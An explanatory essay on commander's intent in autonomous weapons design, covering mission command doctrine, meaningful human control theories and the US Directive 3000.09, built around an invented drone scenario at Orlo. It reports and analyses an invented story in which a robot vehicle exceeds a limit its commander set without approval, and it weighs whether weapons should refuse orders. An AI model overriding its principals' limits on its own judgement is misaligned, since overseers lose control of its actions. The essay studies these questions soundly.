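# Commander's Intent in the Design of Autonomous Weapons, and Whether Developers Can Anticipate It

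## Commander's intent, autonomous weapons and the people who shape them

A commander's intent is a short statement of a military operation's purpose and the situation the commander wants when it ends. Officers write one so that their subordinates can keep acting sensibly when the plan no longer fits events. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human input once a person has switched it on. Like a subordinate out of radio contact, it can follow only the guidance that people supplied beforehand. Much of that guidance comes from people other than the commander, including engineers, officials and lawyers who decided, months or years before anyone had a mission for the weapon, how it would behave.

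### What a commander's intent contains

Armed forces differ slightly on the parts of commander's intent. The US Army lists the operation's purpose, its key tasks and its end state, meaning the conditions that should hold when the operation is over. *Command* (2024), the Australian Defence Force's basic doctrine on the subject, lists purpose, method and end state. "Method" is close to a list of key tasks, because it means the main things the force as a whole must do, and *Command* warns that it should point subordinates to what they have to accomplish and let them decide how.

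The American format has changed over the years. An older US version also used "purpose, method, endstate". A paper from the Center for Army Lessons Learned, a US Army body that collects experience from exercises and operations, describes officers arguing over whether the newer version, in which an expanded purpose was optional, was any better. Its author cared less about the format than about whether subordinates one and two levels down knew roughly what they must accomplish and why, and how the battlefield should look at the end.

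An invented order shows the parts at work. A battalion commander writes to the commander of one of her companies:

- Mission: Take the bridge at Orlo by 06:00 and hold it.
- Purpose: The brigade must get its supply column over the river before enemy reserves arrive from the north.
- Key tasks: Secure a crossing that can carry heavy trucks, block the north road, and keep the fighting away from the hospital.
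- End state: The column is across, the enemy reserves are still outside the town, and the hospital is working.

The first line is the task and the other three are the intent. At 04:30 scouts report that the enemy has blown up the bridge. A company commander with only the first line would have to stop and ask for new orders. With the other three, he can move his troops to a ford two kilometres downstream, because the bridge was only a means of getting the column across. He also knows that the hospital still matters at the ford.

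The Australian Defence Force advises keeping the whole statement to no more than a few brief paragraphs and, where necessary, naming the available resources and the constraints. It says commanders should write the statement themselves, even if their staff help, and deliver it face to face where they can, because subordinates sometimes misunderstand it and should be able to ask about anything unclear.

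In mission command, the style of command that depends on such statements, superiors say what they want achieved and why, and subordinates decide how. The US Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019), its manual on command and control, traces the idea to the German *Auftragstaktik*, literally "mission-type tactics", which grew out of the Prussian reforms that followed Napoleon's victory at Jena in 1806. Reformers such as Gerhard von Scharnhorst and, later, Helmuth von Moltke saw that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did, and could take brief opportunities only if they had the authority to act on what they saw. The German drill regulations of 1888 codified the practice after decades of debate and three wars. A superior gave a subordinate a clear goal, the means and a time limit, and expected him to act within the intent even if that meant breaking an earlier instruction.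 Historians still dispute how consistently the German army worked this way.

Under prescriptive command, the commander issues detailed instructions and expects strict compliance. The Australian Defence Force places it at the opposite end of a spectrum from mission command and illustrates both with Lieutenant General John Monash's attack on the French village of Hamel in mid-1918. Monash preferred to lead with tanks, but his subordinates wanted the infantry to lead behind a rolling artillery barrage. He thought either plan could succeed, so he let them use theirs. Once the fighting started, he required everyone to follow one plan and one set of orders. Australian doctrine today leans towards mission command but reserves tighter direction for work such as offensive cyber operations, because of their complexity and risk.

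### Autonomous weapons and the moment of activation

States have not agreed on an international definition of lethal autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026). According to *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), the most cited definition comes from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, "once activated", it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Even a weapon that a person supervises and can stop counts as autonomous, as long as it can attack without further action by that person. The first version of the directive, from 2012, used "human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The 2023 version drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the change makes little difference.

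A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, should engage only targets that an operator has selected. The line between the two categories depends on how specific the operator's choice was. Choosing a particular formation of enemy tanks is specific enough, but choosing a model of tank is not. So a homing missile can be semi-autonomous if a gunner fires it at a column he has picked out, even though it steers itself at the end of its flight. A drone that searches a district and attacks any tank of a given model is autonomous. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, people often confuse these categories, which can lead to dangerous oversights when forces deploy the weapons.

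These definitions date from January 2023. A US presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and called for a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy* from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

The words "once activated" matter because they change when a person last has to make a decision. A soldier with a rifle decides whether to shoot a particular figure while looking at it through the sights. With an autonomous weapon, the last decision a person has to make is to activate it, and at that moment nobody may know which particular objects it will strike. Suppose the company at Orlo blocks the north road by launching a drone at 04:50 to attack any tank it detects there. At 05:20 the drone's camera picks up a tracked vehicle under a tarpaulin. An operator who happens to be watching might step in, but the drone is designed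 to work without that intervention.

People made the decisions about that vehicle in advance, each deciding a part. Someone chose the images used to train the software to recognise a tank, someone set how closely an object must match to count as one, and someone else set the search area and the time at which the drone must give up. These were human judgements, made in general terms by people who could not see the vehicle.

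Much of the international debate stems from worry about this gap. Meaningful human control is the demand that people understand and influence a weapon enough to be answerable for its use of force. Definitions vary, but Hepworth and colleagues, drawing on earlier surveys, list four recurring elements: operators with proper training and information, a workable way to intervene, predictable and well-tested behaviour, and a system of accountability that covers the weapon's whole life. The UN group of governmental experts that discusses these weapons has recently switched to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

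### Who decides what, and when

Officials in the procuring state first decide which missions, environments and kinds of target the weapon is for. They also set the budget and the deadline, which can limit later testing.

The developer is the person or organisation that designs, trains or programs the system, or a model inside it. The developer made most of the choices behind the drone at Orlo, such as which training pictures to use, where to set the matching threshold, and what happens when the radio link drops. A developer may not have had a weapon in mind. For example, a company can sell a general-purpose image-recognition model that another firm later builds into a drone.

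The integrator comes next, and fits the developer's product into military equipment and procedures. Accounts of military AI tend to omit this role. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) describes it in detail for AI that advises governments on whether to go to war, and most of the description also applies to weapons. Integrators work between developers and users who may know very little about each other. They explain to developers how people will use the system, and make sure users understand what the display shows and how to query it. When something goes wrong, people usually blame a design fault or a user error and overlook the integrator's part.

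Müller and colleagues give an example from 1942, when the Japanese navy kept reusing the same codeword for a location. The Americans suspected that it stood for Midway, so they broadcast a false message that Midway was short of water. The Japanese passed the news on using the codeword, which confirmed the suspicion. A mathematically sound cipher can still fail this way because of the habits of the people using it, and it is the integrator's job to shape those habits.

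The legal reviewer assesses whether the weapon is lawful. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon's use in some or all circumstances. This duty, known as a weapons review, applies during study, development, acquisition and adoption, so a reviewer may see the same design more than once. US Department of Defense rules require a preliminary legal review before formal development and a completed one before fielding.

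A commander with an actual mission becomes involved only after all this. She decides whether the weapon suits the mission, where and for how long her troops may use it, and under what limits. Under Australian doctrine, she is also accountable for whatever her unit does or fails to do, including things she did not know about. The operator, who at Orlo might be a corporal with a tablet, then activates the weapon, supervises it if the design allows, and may be able to switch it off. US policy ties the weapon's limits in time and area to the intentions of both commander and operator, though most of the weapon's behaviour is already set in software by this stage.

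In practice, the sequence is less orderly. Müller and colleagues want integrators included from the first discussions. Developers also return to the weapon after it is fielded, and the US directive requires testers to confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram its autonomy software using new data. Within months, the drone may behave somewhat differently from what its commander had learned to expect.

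### Three things called intent

The word "intent" covers three different things in this field, and they can disagree.

A commander speaks or writes the doctrinal statement, and other people can read it, repeat it back and compare it with what happened.

A mental intention is what a person means to bring about, whether or not she has told anyone. The Orlo order does not mention prisoners, but the battalion commander may badly want some because the brigade knows so little about the enemy reserves. A subordinate who has worked with her for a year might guess this. When AI researchers talk about aligning a system with someone's intent, they usually mean getting it to try to do what that person wants, which is closest to this mental sense.

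A system's intended use is the set of tasks, targets and conditions for which its developer built and tested it. If the developer tested the drone on open desert roads in dry weather, a wooded road at Orlo in the rain falls outside its intended use, however well the commander writes her order.

All three senses of intent appear in the US directive. It defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators "did not intend" as targets, which refers to what those people had in mind. The same definition also covers collateral damage beyond what is consistent with the law of war, the rules of engagement and "commander's intent", which is the doctrinal term. A "failure" includes a system's inability to perform "as intended or designed", which refers to the intention of whoever specified and built it. The drone at Orlo could do what its makers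 designed it to do, on a road like the ones they tested, and still hit a tracked vehicle that nobody in the battalion would have chosen.

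## Whose intent an autonomous weapon should serve

The state that fields an autonomous weapon, the developer who builds it, the commander who plans the attack and the operator who switches it on each have a claim to have their intent served. When they want different things, the weapon's design will favour some of them over others. Another view is that law and morality should bind the weapon whatever any of them intends. At Orlo, all four parties' intentions and the demands of law and morality could conflict within a few minutes.

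### Four directions at once

Suppose the drone passes over the vehicle under the tarpaulin and keeps searching. At 05:46 it detects four enemy tanks moving slowly down the north road, 900 metres from the hospital. Its single warhead is too small to harm the hospital from anywhere on the road.

- The operator: The corporal wants to hit the lead tank immediately, because in another minute it will be able to see his section and fire on it.
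- The commander: The battalion commander wants to keep the enemy reserves out of the town. At 05:53 the tanks will reach a narrow culvert, still within a kilometre of the hospital, where one wreck would block the road for the other three. Her intent points to waiting.
- The rules of engagement: These are the state's orders on when its troops may use force. They require permission from brigade headquarters for any attack within a kilometre of a hospital, so the drone should hold its fire until brigade answers.
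- The built-in limit: The developer made the drone disarm itself an hour after launch, because in tests its camera became unreliable as the battery ran down. The hour ends at 05:50.

### The claims of each

The corporal has the most recent information because he is watching the drone's live picture. He can cancel an attack if a bus appears, and his own soldiers will suffer first if the tank survives. But a live picture can give him less control than it seems to. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2023) lists the usual difficulties for an operator in this position: partial information, very little time, and biases from the way a screen presents things. Bode (2025) points out in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that crews of some air defence systems have only seconds to authorise a shot. The corporal may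 also know nothing about the culvert.

The developer's claim is based on knowledge of the machine. The engineers saw the camera fail in testing, and a corporal under fire cannot weigh that risk. A limit the user cannot override also protects people from a user's panic or malice. But the engineers chose sixty minutes without knowing that tanks would reach a culvert in the sixty-third minute, and nobody gave them authority over a battle.

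The state's claim rests on legitimacy. A commander may order an attack only because a state has authorised her to, and the state answers to its citizens and treaty partners for what she does. The state's rules can also account for things she can't see from Orlo, such as how an attack near a hospital would affect an ally's support. The drawback is that these rules are general. Officials wrote the one-kilometre rule for every hospital and every warhead, including warheads far bigger than this one.

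None of these people represents the civilians who live along the north road, which is the best argument for putting law and morality first. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), a paper about AI in general, observes that instructions, intentions and preferences can all be misinformed, irrational or unethical, so a machine that follows them faithfully can still do harm. The paper proposes that people agree on the principles AI should follow, so that some don't impose their views on others.

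The laws of war are probably the closest thing armed forces have to such an agreement, but they mostly define what is forbidden. If the hospital is safe and the road is clear of civilians, it would be lawful to strike at 05:46, to strike at 05:53, or not to strike at all, so someone still has to choose among these options.

### The case for the commander

The argument for giving that choice to the commander is that she has lawful authority over the operation, knows the situation, is accountable for the result, and may understand the purpose of the attack better than the operator does.

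The state gives the battalion commander her authority. She may decide how the battalion uses its drones and tell the corporal to wait for the culvert, but she may not waive the one-kilometre rule, because the state set it. On this premise, her intent ranks above the corporal's and below the state's.

The premise about knowledge needs qualifying, because at 05:46 the corporal knows more than she does about the road, and the engineers know more about the camera. Her information also goes out of date. Israel's Harpy NG, a munition that circles an area looking for enemy radars, can search for up to nine hours after launch, and conditions on the ground can change a lot in that time.

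The commander is well placed to combine knowledge of the weapon with knowledge of the place where it will be used. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, describes an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. Someone who knows this, and knows the local farms, can still use the weapon responsibly by keeping it away from farmland or by launching it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out on their vehicles. The commander can do this only if the developer has told her, in terms she can use, what the weapon confuses.

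Accountability on its own is close to circular as a premise. Armed forces hold commanders to account because commanders direct the fighting, and if operators directed it, armed forces could hold operators to account instead. A more practical version of the premise is stronger. Armed forces already have inquiries and courts that examine what commanders did, so a commander who may face them has a reason to be careful about where she sends a drone. Even then, it is fair to hold her to account only for what she could understand and influence.

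The culvert example supports the premise about purpose. The corporal was right about the danger to his section, but he was thinking about one tank while the commander was thinking about four. However, mission command exists to pass the purpose down to subordinates, and if her order had mentioned the culvert, the corporal might have wanted to wait too. The same reasoning could also favour brigade's intent over hers, since brigade knows better than she does why the supply column matters. The weapon should serve her intent because she decides to use it for this task. Officers above her know the purpose but aren't planning the attack, and the corporal below her may know only the task.

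The premises support a presumption that an autonomous weapon should serve the intent of the commander who commits it, within the limits set by law and the state, and provided she knows how it behaves. This presumption doesn't entitle her to override everyone else.

### What it means to follow someone's reasons

Even if the drone should serve the commander, it could do so in several ways, which the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). An AI system could follow a person's instructions, doing what she tells it to do, or her intentions, doing what she meant. It could also serve her interests, meaning what is good for her, or act on values, meaning what is morally right by her own standards or her society's.

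At Orlo, the commander's instructions, intention and interests, and values, can call for different actions. She ordered an attack on any tank on the north road, so a drone that followed her instructions would fire at 05:46. One that followed her intention would wait for the culvert. Her interests might favour something she hasn't thought of, such as letting the tanks drive into a bog further on. Values would require the drone to hold fire if the crew climbed out with their hands up, whatever she had ordered.

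AI companies often infer what people want from the preferences they reveal through choices such as clicks. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that such preferences may be misinformed or harmful. A weapon trained on a commander's past targets would have the same problem, because the training data would include her mistakes.

Gabriel reports fairly clear agreement among researchers that AI should not take instructions extremely literally. He is also wary of having AI follow intentions alone, because people can express an intention clearly and still be wrong, and a system may meet situations for which its operator never formed an intention. He considers values the best goal for now, although *Position* (2024), a paper on alignment between people and AI, notes that this leaves open which values to use and who should select them. For a weapon, states are the obvious candidates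 to select them, through the law. Gabriel's distinction between intentions and values therefore fits an arrangement in which the commander's intention directs the weapon within limits set by values that other people have chosen.

Another approach starts from responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, build on the idea of "guidance control", which the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed to explain when people are responsible for their actions. Roughly, a person has guidance control when the process that produces an action responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to actions that people carry out through machines, and set two conditions:

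- Tracking: The system can respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- Tracing: It is always possible to trace what the system did back to at least one person in its design or use who properly understands the moral stakes.

Having a person in the loop doesn't guarantee that they understand the attack. Someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on helps cause the attack but understands very little about it.

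*Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) shows how tracing can fail in cars that switch between human and automatic driving. The manufacturer knows the system's limits but uses terms and conditions to pass responsibility for accidents to the driver. The driver accepts that responsibility but badly overestimates the car. As a result, nobody both understands the system and is responsible for its accidents. A commander who signs for the Orlo drone without hearing about its camera is in the same position as this driver.

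Tracking is harder to apply, because there are several people whose reasons the drone could track. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes tracking as the degree to which a system's behaviour varies with the goals, intentions and moral reasons of its "designated" controllers, so someone has to choose those controllers. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio count a car's driver, its designers, policy-makers and even society as a whole among its possible controllers. They say engineers must first establish "which reasons of which humans are relevant".

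They rank reasons by how closely each one influences what the system does. A driver's intention to turn right at the next corner is near the action, her plan to get home by six is further away, and the social norms behind the traffic rules are further still. Nearer reasons tend to be simpler and closer in time to the action. At Orlo, the corporal's wish to hit the lead tank is nearest, followed by the commander's plan for the culvert, the rules of engagement and the laws of war. The developer's limit is hard to place because the engineers had their reason for it long before the battle, yet at 05:50 the limit affects the drone more directly than anything the commander wants.

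The scale makes it easier to see who influences the drone and how directly, but it doesn't rank their authority. If the nearest reason always took priority, a corporal's intent would override the brigade's. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that designers still have to make moral choices.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also raise a worry that applies to the commander. A familiar engineering model divides driving into planning a route, manoeuvring, and operating the controls. On that model, a person could count as in control of a car because it follows her very general plan, even though she doesn't understand or control the processes in between. A commander's intent is also a very general plan. If it is the only thing connecting her to the weapon's behaviour, she has the kind of control they consider too weak.

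Wood thinks tracking is too strict a requirement. Suppose he sets his office thermostat to 72°F, and then a colleague with a medical condition that makes a cold room dangerous visits. He now has a moral reason to turn up the heat, but the thermostat can't respond to that reason. The thermostat is still under his control, and if he forgets about his colleague, the failure is his. He adds that nothing in international law requires a weapon to respond to reasons.

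In his view, people control an autonomous weapon through decisions they make before launch. Its hardware limits what it can do. For example, a drone with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away. The people who deploy it then choose the place and time, and set targeting parameters such as how confident the software must be, which sensors must agree, and which markings rule out an attack. A weapon used this way is "will-extending" because it carries out what a person has already decided. This holds only if the person knows the weapon well enough to foresee roughly what it will do and to narrow the possible outcomes.

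The thermostat is an easier case than a weapon, because nobody is trying to fool it and the office stays where it is. A weapon faces an enemy who hides and moves, in places where civilians may arrive after launch. Wood answers that all weapons carry some such risk. A grenade may kill someone the soldier didn't know was in the building, and we still say that the soldier controlled the grenade. This argument is persuasive for a flight of a few minutes over a road that someone has just checked, but much less so for nine hours over a district. Wood himself says that responsible use requires narrow limits on time and area.

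On his account, the Orlo drone would remain under the commander's control if it disarmed at 05:50 while the tanks were still coming. If she knew about the one-hour limit and launched at 04:50 anyway, she planned badly. If nobody had told her, it would be hard to call the drone an extension of her will, because she couldn't have foreseen what it would do.

### Command in place of control

Hepworth and colleagues go further and argue that "control" is the wrong aim. They take control to mean that a person supervises the system and can step in. That requires a radio link, which the enemy will try to jam, and it gives up the speed that made autonomy attractive. They propose meaningful human command, in which a commander sets the purpose, the limits and when the machine must report back, and the machine works out the rest. The term comes from a 2023 paper by Kate Devitt, who modelled her version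 on the advance care directives patients write in case they later can't speak for themselves. Hepworth and colleagues base their version on mission command.

Under this proposal, designers and military users would work together to give the weapon constraints and preferences similar to those that guide the commander, and commanders would train with it until they knew its limits. Designers would not need to predict its every action. Accountability would rest more on the controls and norms of the whole unit than on whether one individual could have stopped the weapon.

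Much of this is close to Wood's position, since both rely on decisions people make before launch. But Wood insists that machines only execute processes, while Hepworth and colleagues want the machine to show "disciplined initiative", the doctrinal term for acting independently within the commander's intent. They illustrate this with an invented story.

In the story, a robot vehicle is carrying an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander has told it to report, with a recommendation, if a change of route adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent, and the radio fails. The vehicle takes the detour without an answer, because the purpose was to save the soldier's life while staying hidden and avoiding delay. The commander hears about the detour partway through and approves.

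Hepworth and colleagues use the story to revise Robert Bunker's earlier assessment of which principles of mission command machines can satisfy. Bunker gave a mixed verdict on shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change all four to yes, with qualifications for shared understanding and initiative. A story can show that an idea makes sense, but not that a machine could satisfy these principles, because its writers decided that the vehicle would choose well.

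A drone that treated its limits the same way might stay armed after 05:50, proceed without brigade's permission and hit the lead tank on the culvert at 05:53. The ambulance case differs because the commander in that story set the 5 per cent limit herself, to help the mission, so relaxing it for the mission's sake was consistent with what she wanted. Other people set the limits at Orlo, for reasons that go beyond the mission. The commander in the story could also have called the vehicle back, whereas nobody can call back a warhead after it has detonated.

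If the commander's intent governs within limits that others set, the drone should hold its fire while someone asks brigade for permission, and disarm at 05:50 if no answer has come. The company then has to stop the tanks with something else, and the corporal's section may suffer for it. If permission arrives at 05:49, the culvert is out of reach, but destroying the lead tank where it stands, as the corporal wanted all along, would still slow the enemy and so serve the commander's intent.

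If permission arrives at 05:51, the state's rule allows a strike but the developer's limit still prevents it. Officials bought the drone with that limit and could have asked for a different one, so the limit undermines the state's authority less than it may seem to. The commander could have avoided most of the problem by asking brigade about the culvert the evening before and launching later.

### When the commander's intent is unlawful

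Suppose the battalion commander orders the drone to attack ambulances leaving the hospital. A human subordinate would have to refuse because the order is plainly criminal, but if the drone's job is to serve the commander's intent, it seems it would have to obey.

Veluwenkamp (2022) argues in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that a system under meaningful human control must track normative reasons, meaning reasons that really count for or against an action. On that reading, a drone that perfectly carried out a murderous wish would not be under meaningful human control.

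He adds that if tracking helps to settle who is responsible for an action, some reasons must belong to particular people. This conflicts with many versions of consequentialism, the family of moral theories that judge actions by their results, because on those versions everyone has the same reasons. The corporal, for example, may have a special duty to protect his own section that a staff officer at brigade doesn't have. So designing a drone to respond only to good reasons would not settle whose reasons it should respond to.

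Wood would leave it to people, rather than weapons, to refuse criminal orders. A man who fires a rifle blindly into the air controls the rifle and is using it criminally, and we blame him rather than the rifle. Likewise, a commander who sends a drone to attack ambulances controls the drone and is to blame for the attack.

That settles who is to blame, but it doesn't protect the people in the ambulances. An order like this normally has to pass through several soldiers, any of whom might refuse. A commander with a drone may need only one corporal to carry it out, or nobody. If an autonomous weapon removes the people who could have refused, there is a good argument for designing it to reject some of the orders they might have refused.

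This doesn't mean the drone should judge the lawfulness of every order. Whether an attack is proportionate depends on how the expected harm to civilians compares with the military advantage, and the drone has very little information about either. If it refused whenever its software flagged an order as possibly unlawful, it would sometimes abandon soldiers who were lawfully defending themselves. The enemy could also learn to trigger refusals, perhaps by painting red crosses on tanks.

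A short list of fixed prohibitions is more promising. Wood mentions lists of "no-strike" markings that users could load in advance, and one of these could cover ambulances. It would stop a criminal commander only if she couldn't delete it alone, so the state would have to require someone outside her command to approve any change. In unclear cases, the drone could hold fire and refer the decision to a person. These safeguards depend on the camera recognising an ambulance in smoke or at a bad angle, so a fixed prohibition would block only some criminal orders.

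### When many people share the decision

One can also doubt that there is a commander's intent for a weapon to serve. By the time the drone launches, officials, engineers, integrators and the corporal have all shaped what it will do. Bode makes a related argument that agency, the ability to make choices and act, arises from the interaction between people and machines, and that nobody can fully understand it by looking at either alone. The way they work together affects how much room there is for human agency and for the machine's. If so, calling the result "the commander's intent" may overstate her role.

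An ordinary battalion attack depends on many decisions by people other than the commander, yet armies still name one person to set its purpose. When people disagree, that person's purpose prevails, even if others caused much of what happens. Hepworth and colleagues add that a chain of human decisions leads up to the deployment of any autonomous weapon, so there are always people to ask about that deployment.

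Bode's argument has more force when the person in charge has little real influence. She warns that people in the loop may only appear to be in control, while others still treat them as the main moral decision-makers. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. A commander could easily end up in this position if she received a drone with settings she couldn't change and a manual she had no time to read. Attributing the attack to her would then do little except determine who gets the blame. Her claim to govern the weapon is weak unless the people who made decisions about it before her left her something to decide.

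### When software shapes the intent

Armed forces increasingly use AI to help plan operations as well as to carry them out. Bode divides the work of this decision-support software into describing a situation, predicting what will happen and recommending what to do. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, published by the Canadian peace organisation in 2025, discusses Thunderforge, a US project to give military planners AI support for planning and decisions, and warns that future systems might need people only for final approval. If software like this recommended that the commander at Orlo block the north road, the intent she wrote down may reflect that recommendation more than her own judgement.

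Wood considers decision-support software a more serious threat to human agency than autonomous weapons. A person who deploys an autonomous weapon has to think through the attack beforehand, including the targets, the bystanders and the limits. With decision-support software, the recommendation often comes first and shapes the person's thinking. People also tend to trust automated outputs more than their own judgement. Bode says this tendency, called automation bias, gets worse under the pressure and stress typical of war. Wood calls a system "will-offloading" when people defer to it in this way, even if a person formally approves every strike.

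Staff officers have always shaped commanders' intents too, and nobody concludes that the intents weren't really the commanders'. A commander can question and reject software's advice, just as she can a staff officer's. But after a year of working with her intelligence officer, she probably knows what he tends to miss, and she can ask him why he thinks the enemy will come from the north. Software may give her no useful answer, and Bode notes that its outputs often lack the context people need to make sense of human behaviour.

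If seeing the software's recommendations first is part of the problem, it might help for the commander to write her purpose and end state before opening them, and then use the software to compare ways of getting there. This would at least leave a record of what she wanted before she saw any suggestions, although she would still rely on the software for much of what she knew about the enemy.

Wood presents his distinction as a brief first look, and he allows that design and training can make some decision-support software an aid to judgement. The distinction works better when applied to uses of a machine than to kinds of machine. A commander who asks software to check her own plan is using it to extend her will. If she launches the Orlo drone because software recommended it, she has handed over the decision before the drone takes off, however carefully she sets its search area.

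## How law and policy make the commander's intent a design requirement

Since 2012, US policy has required the people who design and test autonomous weapons to fit them to what commanders and operators intend. American diplomats have defended the same idea abroad against governments and campaigners who want the law to require human control.

### The American case in 2018

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In August 2018, the US delegation submitted a working paper, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*, to the treaty's group of governmental experts. The paper's central claim is that the key issue is making sure machines help carry out "the intention of commanders and the operators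 of weapons systems".

The paper links this claim to the law of war by arguing that a commander who means to fight lawfully and spare civilians is more likely to succeed with a weapon that does what she intends. That is true to a point, but it assumes that her intentions are lawful and that she knows enough for them to produce lawful attacks.

On this view, the main danger is an unintended engagement. Accidental attacks on civilians or friendly troops are clear examples. The United States added that even an attack on an authorised target could be unintended if circumstances change before the weapon strikes, for example because the two sides have agreed to a cease-fire.

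Suppose the brigade at Orlo agrees to a truce at 05:30, while the drone is still searching. When the corporal launched the drone at 04:50, the battalion commander wanted it to attack tanks, so a strike at 05:46 would match her intention at launch. The strike is unintended only if we judge it by what she would want at 05:46, knowing about the truce. The drone can't learn of the truce unless someone reaches it by radio. Without a radio link, the only protection is a short interval between launch and strike, and the American paper cites the Pentagon's rule on time limits on this point.

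The paper describes three practical measures. Engineers test the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy trying to defeat it, and look for behaviour nobody expected. The armed forces train commanders and operators in what it can and can't do. Designers give it an interface that a trained operator can easily understand, with feedback on its status and clear steps for switching functions on and off.

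To argue for training, the United States cited studies of accidents in which Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft, and concluded that such failures often come from operator error. But some air defence crews have only seconds to authorise a shot, so a design that gave them more time might prevent some of these errors.

None of these measures requires a machine to make legal judgements. The United States gave two examples of how a person can make those judgements in advance. A commander can confine a weapon to an enemy headquarters complex, where the whole area is a lawful target, much as she would with artillery. Engineers can also tune a weapon's sensors to a signal that only military equipment emits, such as certain radar frequencies. The Orlo drone is a harder case, because civilians also use the north road and a tank can look like other tracked vehicles.

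### The clause on intentions

The American measures came from Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense issued in November 2012 and replaced in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, who led the revision, called it "not a major policy change", Inside Defense reported at the time. Most of the policy carried over, but the department changed several words that matter to engineers.

| | 2012 | 2023 |
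|---|---|---|
| What testing and training must do | "Ensure" that the weapon meets the standard | "Provide sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Limits that must fit commanders' and operators' intentions | Time | Time, geographic area, and other relevant environmental and operational constraints |
| If the weapon can't keep within them | End the engagement, or "seek" operator input before continuing | End the engagement, or "obtain" operator input before continuing |
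| Whose intentions define an unintended engagement | "Human operators" | "Commanders or operators" |

Adding geographic area fills a gap in the 2012 clause on intentions. A drone that attacked the wrong town at the intended time would have satisfied that clause, although it would have breached the separate requirement to function as anticipated.

Replacing "ensure" with "sufficient confidence" made the standard more realistic, since no amount of testing can guarantee how software will behave in a war. But somebody now has to decide how much confidence is sufficient, because the directive gives no figure. In its glossary, minimising failures means reducing the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The department ruled out reading this as a demand for the lowest possible risk, which would require a weapon that never fired.

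The 2023 wording changed "seek" to "obtain", so a drone that radios its operator and gets no reply must break off, because it has sought input but hasn't obtained any. The robot ambulance in Hepworth and colleagues' story took its detour without waiting for an answer. A weapon that exceeded its limits in the same way during an attack would breach the clause.

Adding commanders to the definition of an unintended engagement brought it closer to making the commander's intent decisive. The 2012 definition mentioned that intent only as one of the limits on collateral damage. Neither version explains what happens when the commander and operator want different things. If the corporal wants to hit the lead tank at 05:46 and the commander wants to wait for the culvert, the directive leaves the chain of command to settle it.

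In 2012, the US Department of Defense required that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms not start choosing their own targets if communications failed. Its 2023 policy has no direct equivalent. Instead, it classifies a drone designed to choose targets when its radio fails as having an autonomous mode, so the drone normally needs approval from senior officials.

The directive also places duties on commanders. Garamone (2023) reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that the revision still requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to do so with appropriate care and within the law of war. The heads of the US combatant commands must also use the weapons in ways consistent with how they were designed and tested. If the Orlo battalion were American and the engineers had tested the drone only on open desert roads, sending it up a wooded road in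 the rain would probably break this rule.

### From a sentence of policy to a test flight

The geographic requirement shows how policy affects an engineer's work. It starts as a general rule that the weapon must complete its attacks within an area consistent with commander and operator intentions.

The US Department of Defense then requires three senior officials to review the design before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They must verify that the design keeps attacks within such an area. Since 2023, they must also check whether the design, together with the plan for using the weapon, accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets.

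Someone must then turn the policy into what the directive calls "concrete, testable requirements". For the Orlo drone, an engineer might write:

- The operator can enter a boundary of up to 20 points before launch.
- The warhead cannot arm while the drone is outside the boundary.
- If the drone's estimate of its position could be wrong by more than 50 metres, the warhead disarms within two seconds.

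Testers can check all three. They might park an old tank 100 metres outside the boundary, jam the drone's satellite navigation, and see whether the warhead arms.

Suppose they fly 100 such tests and the drone never breaks a rule. If every flight has the same independent chance of a breach, *p*, the chance of 100 clean flights is (1 − *p*)^100. That is about 5 per cent when *p* is 3 per cent, so the testers can be roughly 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3 per cent. To be as confident that it is below 1 per cent, they need about 300 clean flights. Both results hold only for conditions like those in the tests, and an enemy with a new kind of jammer can change those conditions.

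Nobody in this process compares the drone's behaviour with a commander's intention, because no commander has a mission for it yet. In practice, "consistent with commander and operator intentions" comes to mean "obeys the boundary the operator entered". If the corporal draws the boundary 200 metres short of the culvert, the drone can obey it and still let the tanks through.

Before a weapon is fielded, officials must complete a second set of checks, verifying its performance in realistic conditions, its interface, the training and the legal review. These checks do not include the specific item about intentions. The general policy on intentions still applies, but no official has to confirm separately that the finished weapon meets it. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need, and some weapons are exempt from them, including certain supervised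 systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles.

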